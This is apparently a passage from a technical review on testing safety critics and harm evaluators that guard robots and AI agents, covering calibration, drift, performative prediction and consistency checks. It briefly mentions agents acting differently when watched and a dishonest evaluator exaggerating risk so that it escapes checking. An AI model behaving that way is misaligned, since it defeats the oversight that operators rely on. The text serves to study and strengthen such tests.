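Some critics assume a policy other than the one normally in use. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a critic for a walking robot that has a separate recovery policy for getting out of trouble. The critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have if the recovery policy took over now. Because this estimate isn't a probability and doesn't describe what the robot will do under its normal policy, a tester can't expect it to have the scale or drift of an estimate of the probability of harm.

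A critic's estimates also depend on the policy that generated its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues warn against training a critic on an agent's entire history. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so a cautious action may be followed by several reckless ones and then a failure. A critic trained on this data will overestimate the probability of failure after the cautious action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it was already blocking actions.

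### Estimates that are too low, and deliberate pessimism

Choosing the action with the lowest estimate also biases the result downward when the estimates contain errors. Suppose two actions both have a true failure probability of 0.10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.12. The lower estimate is 0.08 three-quarters of the time, so it averages 0.09, even though each estimate averages 0.10. The recursion passes this error back to earlier states.

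Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, checked whether this happens in practice. They compared critics' estimates of the total discounted cost of unsafe behaviour with true values calculated by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training, in several environments and with two training methods. Their remedy is to store unsafe states and add extra cost to any state that resembles them.

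Jang and colleagues ran into a related problem with a robot arm that had to pour almonds into a pan. At each step, the program sampled 50 possible actions and scored their safety. Picking the highest-scoring action worked less well than picking the tenth highest, because the top-scoring actions were more likely to be unlike anything in the training data.

An agent that looks for the lowest estimate will tend to find the critic's mistakes. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why this is worse for safety than for ordinary rewards. A reward critic can be useful if it ranks actions correctly, even if all its values are wrong, but a safety critic's values must also be accurate because the guard compares them with a fixed limit.

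One response is to make the critic pessimistic on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a second term to the usual squared TD error:

α × (average Q for logged actions − average Q for the current policy's actions)

Training minimizes this term, which lowers the estimates for logged actions and raises them for actions the current policy would choose. The increase is greatest for actions that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried, and α sets its strength. When the agent acts, the guard draws actions from the policy until one has an estimate below the limit. If none of 100 draws does, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate.

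The limit changes during training. If χ is the highest acceptable failure rate, the limit for a single action is (1 − γ) × (χ − the recent failure rate). With χ = 0.03, a discount of γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, the limit is 0.0003. If more than 3% of recent runs failed, the limit is negative, so no action can pass and the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each update is at most

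χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and δ limits how much the policy can change in one update. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates how much an action adds to the risk, and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. A more pessimistic critic has a larger Δ, which lowers the bound. But with a discount of 0.99, the last term is 9,900 × √(2δ) × ε, so the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless the updates are tiny, the policy's choices hardly affect the risk, or the critic is very pessimistic.

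In five simulated tasks, which included pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Each task had four training runs. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, mostly early in training, when the critic was inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that some failures are unavoidable because the critic learns to recognize failure only from examples of it.

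A pessimistic critic may be the right choice for a guard, because blocking a safe action often does less harm than allowing a dangerous one. However, an overestimate of unknown size isn't a probability, and its size usually varies from state to state. If the critic becomes less pessimistic during a run, its estimates will drift downwards. A pessimistic design also doesn't ensure that every estimate is high enough. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate from several critics. This raised the predicted cost, but on some steps the estimate could still be below what the next step's cost and estimate required.

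### Do the outputs match failure rates?

Most experiments with safety critics measure how often the agent fails, which is a weak test of calibration. A guard whose estimates are all three times too high blocks the same actions as an accurate one if its limit is also tripled. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both the limit and the discount for each task. *SEVI* (2026) sets its limits using 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task, which gives 0.44 for plucking a block, 0.61 for moving a nut and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug. These limits are cut-off points on a scale that differs between tasks, since they would be unacceptably high as real probabilities of failure.

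Jang and colleagues also complain that the outputs of earlier critics are not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe. However, their own experiments also report safety and task performance, but not how well the predicted survival probabilities match the observed ones.

Other researchers test whether a critic ranks states correctly. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), the 10% of states with the highest risk scores had a collision rate 6.88 times the overall rate. This is good evidence that the critic is informative, but it doesn't show that its estimates are the right size. If the overall rate were 1%, those states would have a collision rate of about 7%, and the critic would pass this test whether its estimate for them was 0.07 or 0.70.

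Methods that improve a critic's ability to detect failures can make its calibration worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a classifier instead of using the Bellman recursion. They label each state by whether a four-legged robot stayed up for the next H steps. Falls become rare as the robot improves, so they keep the share of falls in each training batch constant. Suppose 1% of states lead to a fall, but half of the training examples do. The classifier will learn odds that are 99 times too high, so it will give a state with a 1% risk an estimate of 50%. A developer who knows both shares can correct this by dividing the odds by 99.

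Ju and colleagues also use a training penalty that they call temporal consistency. It applies when the safety estimate falls in states that turn out to be safe or rises in states that turn out to be unsafe. This penalty has little to do with the martingale property, and a coherent evaluator can't follow its rule, because each estimate must be made before the outcome of the run is known.

Several recent papers compare predictions with outcomes. A common measure is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts the estimates into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean estimate and the actual frequency of the predicted event. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) applies it to predictors that use camera images to estimate the chance that a system will stay safe. Before correction, probabilities above 0.5 were typically too high. Fitting a correction to real outcomes consistently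 reduced the error, even for predictions far ahead.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measures the calibration of a critic for language models that can call tools. The critic estimates at the start of a question whether the model will succeed:

| Model size and training | Calibration error | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, curated warm-up | 0.043 | 93% |
| 3 billion parameters, curated warm-up | 0.059 | 85% |
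| Either size, no warm-up | 0.238 | – |

Without the warm-up, the critic gave about 0.5 for every question. Its calibration error was therefore the same for both models and mostly reflected the gap between the overall success rate and 0.5.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, whose robot evaluators learn from undiscounted TD errors, add a more demanding baseline, a predictor that always gives the average success rate of the training tasks. Several conventionally trained evaluators hardly improved on this baseline. Most of the TD-trained evaluators did improve on it, and their advantage grew as the run went on. These runs all end, and in the simulated benchmark a run that reaches the time limit counts as a failure, so the recursion has only one solution.

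A developer can also use calibration results to decide how much to trust a critic. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a critic estimates whether a language agent will eventually succeed, and these estimates help train the agent. If the critic's Brier score is poor, or if the critic explains little of the variation in outcomes, the training method gives it less influence.

Even an accurate critic may not prevent failures, because knowing that a run will probably fail doesn't tell the agent how to save it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies a language-model critic that intervenes when it gives a failure probability above 0.6. It either undoes the agent's last action and lets the agent try again, or warns the agent that it is likely to fail. The experiments run each intervention with and without a calibration correction, to separate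 the effect of better probabilities from the effect of intervening. As the title indicates, good predictions were not enough to prevent failures effectively.

Expected calibration error, like the Brier score, is not very informative when harm is rare. If harm occurs in one run out of 20,000, a critic that always predicts a zero probability of harm has an error of only 0.00005.

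## When the policy changes between estimates

A harm estimate depends on the agent's policy, so the right estimate can change even when the agent's situation stays the same. If an operator switches on a guard while the database agent is working, an evaluator that learns of the guard should lower its estimate. In a log of revisions, this change looks the same as drift.

### Two parts of a revision

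Write p_old(s) for the true probability of harm from state s under the old policy and p_new(s) for the probability under the new one. If the policy changes while the process moves from s to s′, the correct revision is

p_new(s′) − p_old(s) = [p_old(s′) − p_old(s)] + [p_new(s′) − p_old(s′)]

The first bracket is news about the state, measured as if the policy had stayed the same. The second is the change in risk that the new policy causes. Suppose the database agent is in state B when its operator installs a guard that halts every run at B2, in time to prevent any loss of records:

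| Next state | Revision | News about the state | Effect of the guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 0.18 to 0.08 = −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.18 to 0.00 = −0.18 | +0.10 | −0.28 |
| Average | −0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |

The news averages zero, as the martingale property requires, and the guard accounts for all the drift.

This works because the guard doesn't affect whether the agent goes to B1 or B2. If the new policy also influences the step itself, the news about the state need not average zero under the old policy. Suppose a new instruction at the start makes the agent choose the live database 90% of the time instead of 50%, but changes nothing afterwards. The second bracket is then zero, and the first averages +0.064, even though the only thing that changed was the policy. It is better in this case to measure the effect of the policy before the step:

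p_new(s′) − p_old(s) = [p_new(s) − p_old(s)] + [p_new(s′) − p_new(s)]

The first bracket is now 0.164 − 0.10 = +0.064, and the second averages zero. The two versions always have the same total, but to separate the parts, a tester has to know when the policy changed.

A policy can change because developers train the agent further between runs, a user gives it new instructions or permissions during a run, or a guard starts to intervene. The agent may also behave differently when it notices that it is being watched, in which case installing the evaluator changes the policy.

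Using an evaluator's estimates can have the same effect. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained their evaluator on runs of a fixed robot policy. They then used it to choose among several possible actions at each step, after simulating the result of each. This raised the success rate of one robot model by 15%. Estimates that were right for the original policy would therefore be too pessimistic, on average, for the robot that used them.

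### A guard at B2

With the guard in place throughout, the true probabilities are:

| State | No guard | Guard halts every run at B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| A1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B2 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

An evaluator that was right about the unguarded agent but has not been told about the guard still gives 0.10 at the start and 0.18 at B. When it sees that a run has been halted, it gives 0. From B, its next estimate is 0.08 or 0, which averages 0.04, so the drift is −0.14. The first step shows no drift, because 0.02 and 0.18 still average 0.10. The tester can detect the error in the starting estimate only by comparing it with the estimates two steps later, which average 0.03. The evaluator's estimates were exactly right a week earlier, but the tester might reasonably conclude that it exaggerates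 the danger of the live database.

The result depends on when the log ends. If the evaluator gives its estimate at B2 before the guard acts, and the log stops there, the sequence is 0.10, 0.18, 0.28. These estimates show no drift and are still correct for the unguarded agent. This follows from a general theorem that a martingale stopped by a rule based only on the information so far is still a martingale. A tester checking estimates of the unguarded risk should therefore record the evaluator's estimate at the moment of the halt, before the evaluator learns of it.

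Dropping the halted runs causes a different error. B then appears to be followed only by B1, with an estimate of 0.08, so the correct estimate of 0.04 at B for the guarded agent looks half as large as it should be. Of 10,000 runs, 7,500 remain, and we would expect 300 of them, or 4%, to end in harm, while the correct estimate at the start is 3%. This error is the reverse of the one caused by dropping harmed runs, and the remedy is similar. If the estimates concern the guarded agent, the tester should enter a 0 for every halted run.

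If the estimates concern the unguarded agent, recording a 0 for the halted runs would be wrong, because nobody knows how those runs would have ended. In the example, 72% of them would have ended without harm, but we can't tell which ones from the log. Their outcomes are missing data, and the data are missing for the runs with the highest estimates.

An evaluator can also pass a test with the guard on and be badly wrong once the guard is removed. The estimates of 0.03 at the start, 0.02 or 0.04 at the next step, and 0, 0.04, 0.08 or 0 at the last step are coherent, and they are calibrated for the guarded agent. But if the developer releases the agent without the guard, the probability of harm at the start is 0.10, more than three times the estimate.

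A change of policy can also cancel out the drift that would have exposed an evaluator's error. Suppose an evaluator of the unguarded agent gives only 0.04 at B, because it underestimates the danger of the live database, but gives correct estimates at B1 and B2. Its drift at B should be +0.14. If the operator installs the guard before the tester collects the data, and the evaluator gives 0 for halted runs, the drift disappears.

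### Predictions that alter outcomes

The guard at B2 follows a fixed rule, but many guards act on the harm estimate itself. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a shift in the data caused by deploying the model, which can make the model's predictions inaccurate or self-fulfilling.

The problem is older than machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that predictions can influence outcomes and still be calibrated, but they did not show how to find such predictions. Perdomo gives an efficient method that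 works even if outcomes respond to the prediction in sudden jumps, though it may have to randomize the predictions.

Suppose a guard checks the estimate only at B2 and halts the run if it exceeds 0.15. The true risk is 0 if the estimate is above 0.15, because the guard halts the run, and 0.28 otherwise, so no single estimate is correct. But the evaluator could give 0.150 in 54% of these runs and 0.151 in the rest. The guard would halt only the second group, and harm would follow in 0.54 × 0.28 ≈ 15% of all the runs at B2. That rate matches the estimates, so any calibration test that can't tell 0.150 from 0.151 would pass this evaluator.

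Those estimates are useless because they halt about half the dangerous runs at random. An evaluator that always gave 0.28 would prevent every loss at B2 but look badly calibrated. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions that shape outcomes can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Medicine has the most experience with this problem, because doctors routinely act on risk scores. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple setting with two kinds of patient. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. A model that was calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each kind of patient,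 the treatment decision did not change or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed the probability of the outcome for either kind of patient. Similarly, an estimate at B can be right for the unguarded agent (0.18) or the guarded one (0.04), but not for both.

The ranking of cases can also mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. It uses tumour growth to predict survival and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the shortest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because its use has harmed the patients with the worst predictions. A guard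 could cause similar harm if halting an agent is dangerous, for instance when the agent has moved only half the records.

A successful guard has the opposite effect. In the database example without a guard, the correct estimates at the last state rank a harmful run above a harmless one 81% of the time, counting ties as half. The guard cuts losses by 70%, but the same estimates, recorded before any halt, then rank only 54% of pairs correctly. An operator who judged the evaluator by its ranking might well switch off a guard that was working.

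### Holding the policy fixed

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy during the test, including the agent's model, instructions and permissions, and any guard. The tester can then apply all the checks from the earlier sections, but the results hold only for that policy. Freezing the policy may not be possible if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test.

Hospitals use a version of this called *silent deployment*, in which a model makes predictions for real patients but staff don't act on the predictions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends it for checking calibration and estimating how often the model would raise an alarm. Once staff act on the predictions, the model is part of an intervention, and the question becomes whether the intervention improves outcomes. An operator can test a harm evaluator silently too, but may have to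 let a run continue after the evaluator has given it a high probability of harm.

### Telling the evaluator which policy is in use

If the policy has to change, the evaluator can receive the policy version as part of the state. An estimate for "state B, guard on" is then separate from one for "state B, guard off".

Training a language model presents the same problem, since the policy changes with every update. According to *$V_0$* (2026), a conventional value model needs continuous updates to keep up with the model it evaluates. The paper proposes a value model that takes information about the policy as an input, so it can assess a new policy without being retrained. This model makes an estimate only at the start of a task, so it produces no series of estimates to check for consistency.

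*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also gives its value model a description of the policy, and reports that even GPT-5 is not an accurate value model without enough knowledge of the model it is assessing. A capable general-purpose evaluator can therefore be wrong because it lacks information about what the agent can do. The paper's value model reasons in words, then scores the chance of success from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. That scale is too coarse for rare harm because the smallest nonzero risk it can express is 10%.

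A version label only helps if the evaluator knows what it means. An evaluator that has never seen a run by version 7 can't infer its risk from the number 7. Separating runs by version also leaves the tester with fewer runs for each one. Some changes have no label, such as when an agent realises that it is being watched.

### Forecasting the change

An evaluator's estimates can drift when the policy changes, even if it is always given the current policy. At B with the guard off, it estimates the probability of harm at 0.18. If operators often install a guard before the next step, its next estimate will be lower on average.

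The martingale property holds again if the evaluator also forecasts the policy. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the guard will be on by the next step. The correct estimate at B is then

0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.145

If the guard stays off, the next estimates average 0.18, and if it comes on, they average 0.04. The overall average is 0.145, so there is no drift when the policy change is treated like any other new information about the process.

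The evaluator now has to predict what its operators will do, which may be harder than predicting what the agent will do. These predictions are also hard to test. If the operator installs the guard a single time, for all runs, the tester has observed only one policy change, however many runs it affected. And if the operator's decision depends on the estimate, the evaluator must again predict the effect of its own estimate.

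Central banks often avoid this task on purpose. The staff of the US Federal Reserve forecast inflation and growth by assuming a path for interest rates, often a nearly constant one, even if nobody expects rates to follow it. *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* (Faust and Wright, 2006) suggests that staff may not want to predict the decisions of their own policymakers. Before that paper, economists usually tested these forecasts as if they didn't depend on an assumed path for interest rates.

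Faust and Wright correct for the assumed interest-rate path by adding terms to the usual regression for the gap between assumed and expected rates. The regression then estimates how much this gap affects the forecast. This is the same idea as separating out the effect of a policy change. The correction can remove apparent errors or reveal new ones. In one version of the test, the Fed's inflation forecasts for two quarters ahead decisively fail the ordinary test but pass the corrected one (p = 0.75). Its growth forecasts for four quarters ahead pass the ordinary test (p = 0.25) but fail the corrected one (p = 0.03).

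These results assume that the bank expected the same interest rates as the financial markets, an assumption Faust and Wright consider too strong. Without it, they found much less evidence of errors, partly because the tests became weak. They warn that substantial errors in a conditional forecast may go unnoticed for a long time. A tester of AI agents is in a better position if the operator records every policy change and any plans for future changes.

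### Reweighting logged actions

A tester may have logs from one policy and want to check estimates for another. If the log records how likely the agent was to take each action, the tester can multiply each case by an *importance weight*:

w = (probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

Suppose the logged agent chose the copy and the live database equally often, and a new version chooses the live database 90% of the time. The weight is 1.8 for the live database and 0.2 for the copy. If the two versions behave identically afterwards, the weighted average of the next estimates is

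0.5 × 1.8 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164

This is the correct starting estimate for the new version, calculated from runs of the old one.

The weights of successive actions multiply. If the agent makes ten such choices in a run, a run in which it chooses the live database every time has a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357. Such runs occur only once in 1,024, but they have a large influence on the average. The average squared weight is 1.64 for one choice and 1.64^10, or about 141, for ten. By a standard approximation, 10,000 logged runs are therefore as informative as 10,000/141, or about 71, runs of the new policy. With twenty choices, they are less informative than a single run of the new policy.

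Consistency checks suffer less from this problem than tests that use outcomes. To compare an estimate with the next one, the tester needs only the weight of the action between them:

E_old[w × p(s′) | s] = E_new[p(s′) | s]

The average squared weight therefore stays at 1.64 however long the run is. Testing the first estimate against the final outcome, by contrast, requires the weights of every action in between. The old policy still determines which states appear in the log, but a coherent evaluator must have zero drift in all of them.

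Even one step can be a problem with a language model, which writes each command as a series of small pieces of text. A command's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the weight of one long command can vary enormously.

The same method can correct for halted runs if the guard sometimes lets one continue. Suppose it halts a random 80% of the runs at B2. Of 2,500 runs at B2, we would expect 500 to continue and 140 of those to end in harm. Counting each continued run five times gives 700 cases of harm, the correct figure for the unguarded agent. The standard error is about 50, compared with 22 if the guard had halted none. If only 1% continue, the tester sees about seven harmful runs, each counted 100 times, and the standard error is about 224.

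If the guard halts every run at B2, reweighting is impossible because the weight would be 1/0 and the log contains no information about what would happen after B2.

### The risk if nobody intervenes

An operator deciding whether to install a guard needs to know the risk without it. The operator can ask the evaluator to estimate that risk, but the estimate is hard to check.

Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguish four meanings of "risk" when a treatment may intervene. They compare them using 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom received a kidney transplant. The table shows the results for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, where harm is death within ten years and the intervention is a transplant. The last column gives the same quantities for the database agent at the start, with the guard at B2:

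| Quantity | Dialysis patient | Database agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm, with interventions as they now occur | 43% | 3% |
| Harm before any intervention | 34% | 3% |
| Harm or an intervention, whichever comes first | 95% | 28% |
| Harm if nobody intervened | 59–62% | 10% |

Researchers often don't make clear which quantity they mean. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients. For five models, researchers stopped following patients at the transplant. For three, they counted deaths after it, and for another three they excluded patients who received a transplant. For the other five, they did not report what they had done.

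The first three quantities concern events that either happen or don't, so we can check the estimates against outcomes. Those estimates become wrong if doctors change which patients they treat. The fourth quantity does not depend on how often doctors intervene, but it describes something that never happened to the patients who received a transplant. To estimate it, van Geloven and colleagues need three assumptions, each of which can fail for an AI agent.

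One assumption of reweighting is that the data include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. Suppose half the runs at B2 have no backup and a 50% risk of harm, while the rest have a backup and a 6% risk. The overall risk is 28%. If a human operator checks for a backup and halts the runs without one, but the log doesn't record the check, the estimate from the remaining runs is 6%. Reweighting based on the log can't correct this error, and the error can't be detected from the log.

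People or agents must also behave as they would without the intervention. An agent that knows about the guard may be careful because of it. If it would choose the live database 90% of the time without a guard, the unguarded risk at the start is 0.164 instead of 0.10. A tester who has only guarded runs can't discover this difference in behavior.

Finally, some cases of every kind must have gone without the intervention. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) states the same requirement for predicting risk without treatment. A guard that halts every run at B2 violates this requirement. Suppose an evaluator estimates the unguarded risk as 0.60 at B2, 0.34 at B and 0.18 at the start, and gives correct estimates elsewhere. These estimates are coherent, since 0.60 and 0.08 average 0.34, and 0.34 and 0.02 average 0.18. The true risk at B2 is 0.28, but no run will reveal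 the error while the guard is in place.

Statisticians have methods for comparing such estimates with data when the assumptions hold. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) provides measures for cases where a treatment continues over time and the outcome may come late. The alternative is to leave some cases without the intervention. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers withholding a clinical model's output for randomly chosen patients, and warns that this may put them at risk once doctors rely on the model. For the database agent, letting 500 runs continue past B2 would lead to about 140 losses of customer records. A developer can avoid these losses by using a simulated database, but the results apply to a real one only if the agent treats the two alike.

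Asking for two estimates, one if the guard halts the run and one if it doesn't, makes the policy explicit. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that this removes the effect of the prediction on the outcome, because the guard's response is now part of the question. But the two estimates still determine what the guard does, and a dishonest evaluator can exploit this by exaggerating the risk of continuing. The guard will then halt the run, and the exaggerated estimate will never be compared with an outcome. To solve this, the paper proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

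## Logical consistency checks on language-model forecasters

If the agent's policy changes between two estimates, a tester can mistake the effect of that change for drift. The tester can avoid this by asking the evaluator several related questions at the same moment and checking whether the answers are consistent. For instance, the agent can't be more likely to lose customer records by Friday than by Sunday. These checks don't require knowing the outcome or continuing the run. Researchers have tried them mainly on language models that forecast public events.

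The general method comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). The tester finds questions whose true answers must obey some rule, asks the model all of them, and looks for answers that break the rule. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, but the check can't show which.

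### Related questions about harm

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of this kind. The table shows seven of them applied to the database agent at the start of its run. The other three cover rewordings of a question and questions that contain "or".

| Rule | What coherence requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P(harm) + P(no harm) = 1 | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1 |
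| Implication | If X implies Y, P(X) ≤ P(Y) | Loss by Friday ≤ loss by Sunday |
| Conjunction | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | Live database and loss ≤ 0.10 |
| Exclusive types | The types sum to the total | Loss on the copy (0.01) + loss on the live database (0.09) = 0.10 |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
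| Two-step conditional | The same, with three events | 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.07 |
| Expected evidence | P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) + P(not X) × P(Y given not X) | 0.50 × 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.10 |

The implication rule applies to severity as well as deadlines, since losing a thousand records implies losing at least one. Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.06 to a loss by Friday and 0.05 to a loss by Sunday. The probability that the first loss occurs on Saturday or Sunday would then be −0.01.

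The probabilities of different types of harm add up to the total probability of harm only if no two types can happen together. An agent can both leak records and lose them, so the probabilities of a leak and a loss may add up to more than the total. The tester can fix this by subtracting the probability that both happen, or by asking which type of harm will come first.

Rules that only set a limit are weak tests when harm is rare. In the example, the conjunction rule allows any probability from 0 to 0.10 for "the agent uses the live database and loses records", while the conditional rule allows only 0.09.

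### Asking about the next step in advance

The expected-evidence rule is the martingale property applied to a hypothetical next step, as in the coherence check described earlier. The last row of the table shows that the database evaluator passes at the start state. If it gave the live database a probability of 0.70 and left its other answers unchanged, its possible next estimates would average 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.132. That would be an expected upward revision of 0.032 from its current estimate of 0.10, so at least one of its figures would have to be wrong.

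Hypothetical questions can reveal this without running the agent, and they can cover a branch that the agent almost never takes. But they don't show how the evaluator revises its estimate after real new information. The forgetful evaluator from the section on the martingale property loses track of which database the agent is using. It passes this check at B because the tester's questions mention the live database, which it would otherwise have forgotten. Its answers of 0.08 and 0.28 average 0.18, which matches its present estimate, but in real runs its next estimates average 0.10.

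The check also depends on how the question is worded. An estimate of harm "given that the agent chooses the live database" includes any evidence the choice gives about the agent, such as that it is careless. An estimate of harm "if the operator tells the agent to use the live database" leaves out that evidence, so the answers to a question worded this way need not average to the present estimate.

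When there are more than two possible next states, their probabilities must add up to 1, but a model's estimates may not. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, on 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of them right. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. If an evaluator asked about three next states separately and the probabilities again added up to 1.14, a harm estimate of 0.10 in each state would give a weighted total of 0.114, which looks like upward drift even though the estimate never changes. Asking Jev a single question that lists all the possibilities avoids the problem, because its probabilities for such questions always add up to 1.

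In chess, this check can be run where the next state is certain, because a player sometimes has only one legal move. A program's evaluation of the game should then be the same before and after that move. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 400,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. In a related test, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the program's own recommended move. Using eight times as much computation per position made such failures only three to seven times rarer. For another check, which rotates or mirrors the board, a deliberate search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A very capable evaluator can therefore be consistent on average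 and still make rare, severe errors, which a deliberate search is more likely to find than random sampling.

### Measuring an inconsistency

No real forecaster is perfectly consistent, so a tester needs to measure the size of each violation. Paleka and colleagues use the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster. They treat the estimates as prices in a market that pays according to the logarithm of the price. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to r earns log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

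For the negation rule, let p be the estimate for harm and q the estimate for no harm. The bettor moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, which add up to 1. The total profit is

2 log r − log[p(1 − q)] if harm occurs

2 log(1 − r) − log[(1 − p)q] if it does not

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With estimates of 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 whatever happens. With 0.5 and 0.51, the profit is only 0.0001. For every rule, Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so they can compare and add up violations of different rules.

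The same gap yields a larger profit when the estimates are near 0 or 1. Estimates of 0.01 for harm and 0.89 for no harm miss a total of 1 by 0.10. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 miss it by the same amount, but the first pair yields a larger profit, 0.057.

Even so, the threshold is too lenient for rare harm. Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.001 to a loss of records and 0.99 to no loss. The second answer implies a harm probability of 0.01, ten times the first, yet the profit is only 0.005, so the evaluator passes. It also passes under the paper's alternative measure, the *frequentist metric*, which compares the gap with the random error of a forecaster that estimates each probability from 400 simulated runs. A tester could instead compare the two probabilities of harm directly and fail the evaluator if they differ by more than, say, a factor of two.

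Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also use a guaranteed profit, but they let the bettor combine bets on all the questions at once, so their measure covers every rule that connects the questions. If the profit per dollar staked is 0.05, at least one estimate would have to change by 0.05 or more to make the whole set coherent. For example, estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score 0.05, because the smallest repair is to lower each by 0.05.

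### Results for language models

In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent forecasters. When Fluri and colleagues asked them to predict sporting records for successive years, some of the predicted records were worse than those for earlier years, even though a record can't get worse over time.

Paleka and colleagues then ran a larger test of whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They collected questions from two forecasting sites and generated others from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined these into groups of logically related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately. Most forecasters received 5,000 groups, 500 for each of the ten rules. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers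 tested several models twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

Failures were common. On questions from the forecasting sites, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks, 41% of the conditional checks and 47% of the expected-evidence checks.

The next table shows the correlation across forecasters between average violation, measured by the guaranteed profit, and Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

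| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

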